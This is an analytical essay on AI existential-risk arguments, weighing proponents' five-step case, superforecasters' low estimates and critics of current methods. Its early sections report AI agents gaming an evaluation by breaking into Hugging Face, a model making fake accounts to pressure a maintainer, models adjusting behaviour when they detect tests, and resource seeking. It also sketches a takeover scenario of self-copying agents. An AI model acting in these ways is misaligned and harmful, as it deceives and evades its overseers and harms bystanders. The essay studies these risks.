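Two incidents in July 2026 gave stronger evidence for this step than any before them. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. As in the coding example, but on a larger scale, the agents pursued the score in a way that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

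In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so it had learned what people consider wrong but attacked anyway.

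Newer Claude models attacked less in this scenario, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Christiano warned of this problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, saying that AI systems can detect a test and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes good behavior in a test weak evidence of good behavior afterwards.

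Current models do roughly what people ask most of the time, but it is unclear how far to extrapolate from this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize, disagreed about how reassuring this behavior is. Future systems will probably behave well too if good behavior comes from something that training reliably instills. But if it depends on people being able to catch and correct misbehavior, it may not last once they lose that ability. The July incidents show that training sometimes fails, but they do not show that it leaves a model with a lasting ambition, since an agent that cheats to raise its score may have no longer-term plans.

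### Why many goals would be dangerous

Instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to serve many different goals, turns a wrong goal into a threat. An AI whose only aim is to maximize a pension fund's returns over thirty years would benefit from more money, computing power and political influence. Shutdown or new instructions from its owners would end its work, so it would have a reason to prevent both. An AI whose only aim is to cure malaria would have the same reasons, and neither AI would need to be conscious or hate anyone to act on them.

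Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody has set out to misuse it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He added that the main concern of these systems at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, rather than human well-being.

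The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. A simple example shows why it might hold for most goals. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favor any of the ten, nine goals in ten give it a reason to stay on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for idealized agents.

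The calculation treats an AI's goals as random, but developers choose what to train for, and they can aim for goals that make shutdown acceptable. An AI also has much less reason to seek power when its task is small and short. For example, an AI whose only goal is to translate a letter gains little from owning a data center. Proponents reply that companies want agents that pursue large projects for months without supervision, because those are worth the most money, and that resources and staying switched on matter for such projects.

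AI agents did seek resources in summer 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; "So8res" is Soares's username), a review of the year since the book came out, describes incidents including swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien have an obvious interest in describing these events dramatically. But the agents were trying to do well on a test and gathered resources along the way, as the hypothesis predicts. Agents resisting shutdown to pursue some longer plan would be stronger evidence, and the summer's events did not include that.

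### Competition

Proponents argue that a company may build a model it thinks might be dangerous, even though a catastrophe would kill its owners and staff along with everyone else, because stopping alone would barely reduce the risk. If a rival will build the same thing three months later, the company that stops gives up the market and makes the world little safer. Christiano described the attitude as "if I don't do this, someone else will" and warned that it could cause a race to the bottom.

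Theft makes this worse. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gotten inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If intruders like these can get in, a hostile government presumably can too. An adversary might then already have the technology by the time the US discovered that further development was unsafe, and the US would have to choose between continuing and letting the adversary continue alone. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

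The best evidence for this step is that Hubinger and others in the industry put the risk of extinction at 10% or more while their employers keep training larger models. Yet this is also the step people could most easily prevent by choice. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development, and Channel 4 News reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He admits that few people share his view that it should start now.

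### Defeating human resistance

Someone playing chess against the best computer program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Proponents think a conflict with superintelligence would be similar, so they consider it unreasonable to demand an exact story of how people would lose, though many readers still want one.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes a scenario Christiano described in his interview. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside it. Billions of copies, each more capable than a person, take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano added in his lectures that the AI would not have to fight a united humanity, because it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals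 against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company.

The opening of this story has some support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found in early 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. Amodei wrote in a September essay that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Franzen himself is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

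Nobody has evidence about the later part. Computers need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide, and governments would have AI systems of their own. Chess is also a limited comparison, because both sides start with equal pieces and know all the rules. Even if the AI won, it would not necessarily kill everyone. The usual argument is that it would kill people to remove a threat, or would take the land, energy and materials they need to live. But it might also leave many people alive and powerless. That would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, and it is closer to the outcome Christiano describes, from which it "would be hard for humanity to recover".

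### Why proponents expect the worst by default

Many proponents call survival the conjunctive outcome, meaning that it requires many things to go right together. Yet a five-step argument for catastrophe seems to favor optimists, because if catastrophe needs all five steps, people only have to prevent one. Superforecasters similarly say that extinction would take a long series of events.

They argue that breaking any step requires many tasks. To break the second, every AI capable of taking over has to be safe, whoever builds it, for as long as such systems exist. Slowing down would break the fourth, but on Christiano's account it requires companies to notice the danger even though their models can recognize tests, agree to stop, keep the technology from being stolen while they wait, and use the time to find a method of control that works. If each of these has an 80% chance of going well, given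 that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four go well is only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The 80% figure is invented, and using 95% instead would give 81%. Lists like this also tend to leave out second chances. A company that failed to notice the danger at first might notice it after a frightening accident that killed nobody, and safe systems might help to catch unsafe ones. Hinton argues that AI is different from other technologies because people would get no second chance after a takeover. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many failures people will be able to learn from before a takeover.

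Proponents also start from a different base rate. A skeptic might look at earlier technologies, while proponents look at what happened when one species became much more intelligent than the others. Humans reduced gorilla populations without setting out to, by clearing forests for farms, hunting and spreading disease, and gorillas now survive where people decide to protect them. The Neanderthals, who were much closer to us, disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Hinton said in October that people are very likely just a transitional stage in the evolution of intelligence, and that by building AI they are creating alien beings and will no longer be the only intelligent beings on Earth.

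How bad this base rate looks depends on which animals one counts. Rats and pigeons thrive in human cities, and there are far more dogs than wolves. More importantly, people design AI systems, test them, and choose which ones to keep, while gorillas did none of this with humans. This gives people an advantage if training works, so the comparison is only as strong as the second step. Hinton often cites a baby and its mother as a clear case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Evolution gave mothers their concern for babies, and he would like AI developers to find an equivalent.

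### How much proponents disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end of this camp. The passage quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* shows that they mean their book's title literally. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues say that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response, but they think governments can still prevent the catastrophe by halting development. Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded less hopeful. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post dated April 1, 2022, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

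Christiano gives much lower figures for a much shorter period. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He expects developers to slow down somewhat, and says the risk is significantly above 10% if they do not. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, compared the most reckless path, building AI as quickly and easily as possible, to "a coin flip of an AI takeover".

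Wilkins also credits Christiano with the sentence about being "dead or enslaved" within a year. Wennerberg attributes it to a post by Shlegeris about the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. Wennerberg's attribution is more likely to be right, because Wennerberg says where the sentence appeared and what it was responding to.

Hinton said in October that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing extinction in the coming decades, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian. He does not claim to have calculated the figure and says he only wants people to understand that the danger is serious. He compares it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A month earlier he had told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though 1% would be a foolish one. He had once expected the danger in thirty to fifty years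 but now thought it might come within ten, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

Amodei and Yoshua Bengio are harder to classify. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include outcomes other than extinction. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book but does not share their certainty. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, so he evidently thinks a safe design may exist.

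| Who and when | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Extinction, without an aggressive near-term policy response | Above 90% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, no deadline | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
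| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life within a year, by death, enslavement or wider disruption | Maybe 20% |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Extinction in the coming decades | 10–20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover or disempowerment within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz usefully distinguishes four events that such forecasts can refer to: AI takes over AI research, human decisions stop mattering, AIs are visibly in charge, and the last person dies. Years could separate these events, so Christiano could be right about a takeover in 2027 and Hinton right about extinction decades later.

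Some of the spread reflects a real disagreement about whether people will be able to learn as they go. Christiano thinks that fixing the ways models cheat, and grading their work better, will help for the next few generations. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out the rest while they are improving themselves. MIRI does not want to depend on that hope. In the discussion under Bensinger and colleagues' essay, one participant asked whether even three years of working with nearly human-level AI would change the conclusion, and was pessimistic about making the scientific breakthroughs needed to save everyone in that time. A slower pace would remove much of the risk if careful work in those years could succeed. Otherwise it would only postpone the catastrophe, and the sensible policy would be to stop.

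### Is it only theory?

Mechanize complains that the story of doom is unfalsifiable. Proponents wrote down most of the five steps before today's models existed, so critics can fairly suspect that they would have reached the same conclusion whatever the models did. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz remarks that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016. Mowshowitz means this as praise, but a critic could take it as a sign that ten years of evidence made no difference.

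Proponents reply that some of the theory's predictions have come true. Hinton says that a few years ago people thought it was fantasy that AIs would escape control and learn to communicate with each other, and that both have now happened. This is a fair answer to anyone who said that misaligned agents were impossible. People who knew about instrumental convergence would have been less surprised by the events of summer 2026 than people who had never heard of it.

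It is a weaker answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, because proponents can treat an attack by a model as confirmation of their fears and explain good behavior by saying the model may have noticed the test. That explanation is sometimes correct, as the behavior of newer Claude models suggests, but people who use it every time have stopped testing their theory. Better evidence would come from situations in which a model could gain something by misbehaving and had no way to tell that anyone was watching. If models misbehaved less in those situations as they became more capable, the second step would look much weaker. The fifth step would remain untested whatever the result. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* is Irving's (2026) essay about his 50% estimate. If the title is right, people will have to decide on incomplete evidence, and a critic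 can fairly ask why such evidence should yield a number as high as 50%.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline", as Wennerberg notes. On this view, they make AI companies' products sound more powerful and distract from ordinary harms. Alarm about AI did not stop Anthropic's value from passing $2 trillion in its stock market offering. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, observes that Amodei had warned the company's new investors.

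But the charge does not fit many of the people who give the warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. MIRI sells no models and wants governments to shut the whole enterprise down. Coxon, who quit shortly before the offering, wrote that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press sound frightened in private.

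Christiano wants developers to hold off on "training GPT-7" and to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. This would badly hurt the company he helps oversee, so it is hard to explain his proposal as marketing. Amodei's call for cooperation would hurt Anthropic less, since a slowdown that binds every leading company would also protect the ones in front.

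Financial interest can also push risk estimates down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Weeks earlier, he had suggested that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Huang also says that Hinton's estimate isn't based on science or research. Hinton more or less agrees, but thinks zero is much harder to defend.

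Wilkins asks why Christiano, if he believes what he says, sits on OpenAI's board instead of trying to stop its work. Someone who expects others to build the technology anyway can sincerely think they do more good inside the company. But this relies on the reasoning of the fourth step, in which each developer carries on because someone else would.

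## The superforecasters' case for a low risk

The skeptics in the 2023 debate, most of them superforecasters, saw almost no chance of AI ending humanity, but they had little doubt that AI would become very powerful. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, close to the 88% given by the median concerned participant.

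The skeptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is nevertheless 0.12%. Dividing that by their 90% median forecast that capable AI will arrive gives about a 0.13% chance, or one in 750, that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it arrived. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people. But doubts about whether capable AI will arrive clearly explain very little of the low forecast.

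### Starting from the past

The base rate that a superforecaster starts from depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will lose office within a year, and prime ministers in similar countries do so in 20% of years. A bribery scandal might justify raising the estimate to 35% but would rarely justify 90%, because politicians survive many scandals that look fatal at the time.

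The same habit makes superforecasters wary of long theoretical arguments. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, thought the concerned group spent too much time on theories that would have little bearing on reality, and cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail around the world on January 1, 2000. Little went wrong that day, but programmers had spent years repairing old software, so Y2K is better evidence that people deal with dangers they foresee than that such dangers are imaginary.

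One possible reference class for AI risk is humanity's own survival record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of past occurrences and two to the number of trials. For the next century it gives (0 + 1) / (3,000 + 2), or about 0.03%. This figure has two problems. Only a surviving species can check its record, so the record would show no extinction even if the risk had been high. Also, nobody in those 3,000 centuries built a machine that could outthink people.

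Concerned participants preferred the proponents' usual comparison, the fate of other species after humans arrived. In Australia and the Americas, most kinds of large mammals disappeared, though a changing climate may have contributed. But one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans arose. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living alongside something smarter than they are.

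The choice of reference class can matter more than any later adjustment. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right comparison is probably the human record, which implies a risk of 0.03%, but might be the fate of other species, which implies 50%. Giving the second comparison a one-in-twenty chance of being right raises the overall risk to about 2.5%. To arrive at 0.12%, the forecaster would have to give it less than one chance in 500. The 50% is invented, but any large figure would have a similar effect. Someone who puts the risk near one in a thousand must therefore be almost certain that the alarming comparison is wrong. Counting past cases cannot justify that certainty, so the skeptics also need arguments about AI in particular.

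### The many steps to extinction

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the proponents was about how many steps extinction would require. Flint, for instance, reasoned that it would take a complex series of events, each turning out about as badly as it could, and that extinction would be very unlikely if any one of them did not.

Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, put numbers on such a chain. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the same six, and Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

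| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
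| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42% chance of being true, about twice Carlsmith's 21%. They expected capable AI, strong pressure to use it and serious trouble making it safe, but they were optimistic about what would happen next. Even if AI did a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, they gave only a 5% chance that people would permanently lose control.

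Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why splitting an event into stages may make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, but he was wrong to assume that if Trump passed four stages, he would still be as weak a candidate as he had seemed in August.

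Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI. If AI systems have already escaped human control and done a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably more capable, and human safeguards weaker, than a skeptic now expects. A forecaster who gives the next step 5% may still be picturing today's safeguards. Arbital adds that forecasters overlook routes that skip a stage, and that they hesitate to give any stage 95% even when that is justified. Anyone who wants a lower answer can also list more stages. Arbital quotes Yudkowsky, who recommends never using the method.

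Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people who judge the whole chain at once may err in the other direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1974, in a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, that people tend to overestimate the chance of several things all happening, because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% could therefore be too high, just as the 0.2% they reached by multiplication could be too low. Either way, the correction needed to close the gap in the debate would be enormous. Multiplying the skeptics' 0.12% by five, the ratio between those two estimates, gives only 0.6%, while the concerned group's median was 20%.

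### Killing every last person

Many forecasters thought that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill everyone. Hadshar, who summarized the 2022 tournament's written rationales with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. Those tribes alone could keep the number of survivors above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that such people would pose too little threat to give an AI a reason to exterminate them. Some expected the world's armies to fight back, and one team pointed out that AI able to design a biological weapon might also make countermeasures easier to develop.

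This is a good argument about nuclear war or a natural plague, since neither can search for survivors. It is weaker against an AI that could keep searching for them, or one that changed conditions everywhere at once. One team imagined an AI that, without concern for living things, reduces the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would leave people in a remote village no safer than those in a city.

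The superforecasters' median forecasts reflect this difference. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. For AI, the figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Going by these medians, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six.

A takeover can also do harm even if people survive it. If AI seized permanent control and kept ten million people alive, that would not have counted as extinction in the tournament, or as an existential catastrophe in the debate if world output stayed above $1 trillion a year. Many proponents would still call it an existential catastrophe, because people would never again decide their own future. During the debate, one concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe by moving some of the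 probability to takeover, which does not mean they expected a better future.

Carlsmith gave 95% to his last premise, that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters gave it 40%. He regards this as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still only a tenth of his own.

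The debate's participants also forecast an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, which could leave three billion people alive. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 32%. The concerned group's median was 32 times the skeptics' for this event and about 170 times for existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore accounts for part of the gap, but the groups still disagreed widely about the less extreme event.

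### Why AI would want to

Skeptics also doubted that AI would have a reason to kill people. Gus thought a superintelligence might be just as happy doing pure mathematics, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, but suspected that some other skeptics would find this high. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches at home but have never tried to rid the earth of them. Another skeptic expected AI to learn human values from its human-centered training data. A 15% chance at this step is not low enough to produce an overall estimate near 0.1%, so most of the reduction must come from the other steps.

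Skeptics who say that hostile goals are rare are counting only goals that include killing people. Proponents are concerned with any goal that killing people would help achieve, and such goals could be very common. The number of possible goals of either kind doesn't show which ones training will produce.

In 2023, skeptics could fairly say that instrumental convergence was a theory with no real-world demonstration. Dean argued that systems short of superintelligence could not deceive people well, would be caught, and would perform worse because of the effort. The incidents of July 2026 only partly support this. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts show that a system well short of superintelligence will sometimes try to deceive people, though its evaluators found out, as Dean would have expected. Neither that incident nor the break-in at Hugging Face shows any sign that an AI wanted people dead.

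### People will react, and 2100 is soon

Several skeptics thought the concerned group paid too much attention to technology and too little to what people would do about it. Hank expected that if AI caused more and more harm, people would try to stop it or shut it down. Tournament teams with low forecasts expected governments to regulate AI and militaries to keep it from having sole control of nuclear weapons. Some thought AI systems could keep one another in check.

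The debate produced a little evidence for this view. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during those eight weeks, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were starting to take the risk seriously sooner than they had expected.

But people can only react to a danger if it becomes visible in time. One tournament team feared that militaries would hand more decisions to AI because it acts faster, and the pessimists on another team thought regulation was impossible. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of early warning the skeptics were counting on, because it was alarming, public and not deadly. Two months later, Amodei called for companies to pace development, but in November Christiano was still trying to persuade developers to hold off on the next round of training. The warning came early enough to be useful, which supports the skeptics' case,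 but it is less clear that the response has been strong enough.

The skeptics also argue that 2100 is too early for AI to have killed everyone. James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the twenty-second century or later. Superintelligence would first have to arrive, then become misaligned, and then spend a long time trying to kill everyone. The median skeptic did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, and three of the eleven answered "never".

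Estimates accordingly rise with later deadlines. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The debate's skeptics also considered a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. They gave these a 7.6% chance before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the roughly eight centuries after that.

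Faster progress would weaken this argument more than the others. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster's date for AGI was 2047, if it comes this century. That would leave more than fifty years before 2100. AI could still take decades to spread through the economy or gain dangerous abilities, but a skeptic who expects AGI by mid-century can no longer rely on 2100 being soon.

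### Whether the skill carries over to 2100

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one Good Judgment competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, questions were open for an average of 214 days, while the tournament's forecasts for 2100 span 78 years. Evidence on long-term forecasts is scarce. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could beat simple base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. This gives some hope for long-range judgment, but the study did not test superforecasters in particular or cover a period close to 78 years.

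Very small probabilities are hard to check even over short periods. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 separate events a 0.1% chance. If that figure is right, there is a 74% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance is 0.5%, there is still a 22% chance that none will. So even if none of the events happens, the forecaster's estimates could be five times too low. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

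The subject matter is also different. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will reach a certain test score by a certain year but badly calibrated on when it will match human intelligence. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject and how much to give superforecasters' skill at forecasting. On 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

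Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters seems sensible. Their written arguments did not move him much, so he changed his estimate only a little. But he admits that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to explain in writing. He also accepts that if their agreement would have made him more confident, their disagreement must make him somewhat less confident.

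### What a low estimate implies for policy

Participants on the skeptical side still took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One wrote that policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since both figures were "too damn high". With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them amounts to some 48 million expected deaths, or more than 600,000 a year over the rest of the century. Governments regulate cars heavily, and this yearly figure is over half the number of people who now die on the world's roads.

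The tournament's superforecasters also thought AI deserved more attention. They gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. They put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought existing spending on AI risk was too low.

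Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, had expected skeptics to believe that people would make AI safe, and was struck that many mainly expected things to go wrong later. She concluded that both groups had reason to take many of the same precautions, though the skeptics might feel less urgency.

That is right for precautions with small downsides. Suppose a safety-testing rule would remove a tenth of the risk but burden society as much as a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would find the rule just worth having, because it removes 0.012 percentage points. Someone at 20% would think the benefit far outweighed the burden. A skeptic whose estimate is low because they expect governments to act has a further reason to support such rules, since the estimate depends on somebody passing them.

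Measures with serious drawbacks divide the two groups. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development would halve the risk, but would delay new medicines and other benefits so much that it did as much harm as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The halt would lower the risk by ten percentage points for the person who puts it at 20%, and by 0.06 points for the person who puts it at 0.12%. Even someone at 1% would gain only half a point, less than the harm from the delay, so they should reject the halt. On these invented figures, the skeptic who wanted the same policy at 1% as at 25% would be right about safety testing but wrong about a halt.

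## The case that AI is too limited, or spreads too slowly, to be an existential threat

The superforecasters in the 2023 debate expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work but still doubted that it would end humanity. Other critics dispute an earlier step in the argument. Some say that present methods lack something a dangerous AI would need, while others say that society absorbs new technology too slowly for a sudden catastrophe, or that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies are doing now. Journalists tend to call all of these people AI skeptics, but some of their claims have held up much better than others in 2026.

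### What present methods are supposed to lack

Gary Marcus has said for more than a decade that the AI industry relies too heavily on one method. In The New Yorker in 2012, he compared deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, to a better ladder, and warned that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. He repeated the comparison in a later presentation for the International Monetary Fund, where he said AI still struggled with abstraction, such as treating addition as a rule that works for any two numbers, and could not reason dependably about the world. He said it also lacked compositionality, the ability to work out what a sentence means from its parts and their order, which is needed to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog."

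In the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that people should stop focusing only on large language models, and that nobody would ever solve the problem of the models' toxic output. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with other approaches, such as programs that follow explicit logical rules. Hendrix's *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage in which he wrote that general AI must be like stainless steel, stronger than any of its ingredients.

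Marcus also made testable predictions. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from an ordinary description, turning any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and left in 2025 to start his own company, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a paper he published later that year, observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because they already know how objects move. It proposes that AI should learn to predict the consequences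 of actions, largely from video and other sensory data, and then plan by comparing the predicted outcomes.

LeCun also had a mathematical argument that language models should fail at long tasks, however good they are at short ones. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has about one chance in 22,000.

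Most of these claims are now out of date. Language models could answer the table question within about a year. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves writing far more than 10,000 words. LeCun's formula assumes that a mistake can't be corrected, but an agent can run its program, see that it fails and correct it.

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Marcus's bet was about arbitrary proofs, so one result does not settle it, but his side of that item now looks very weak. The proof does not settle whether AI can cook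 in a strange kitchen, which is a different kind of test.

Marcus can fairly reply that Lean is the kind of rule-following program he wanted to see combined with neural networks. This may support his view of how to build AI, but it is no reason to think AI is safer, since a hybrid system is as dangerous as any other system with the same abilities. LeCun's point about the physical world matters more for extinction. An AI that got rid of people would have to run power stations and chip factories without them, and skill at proving theorems is little evidence that it could.

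One of Marcus's old complaints is that developers can never make language models behave reliably. This was a reason for calm while the models were weak, but once they are capable it supports the proponents' case, because it is a version of their claim that training does not dependably produce the goals developers intend.

### AI as normal technology

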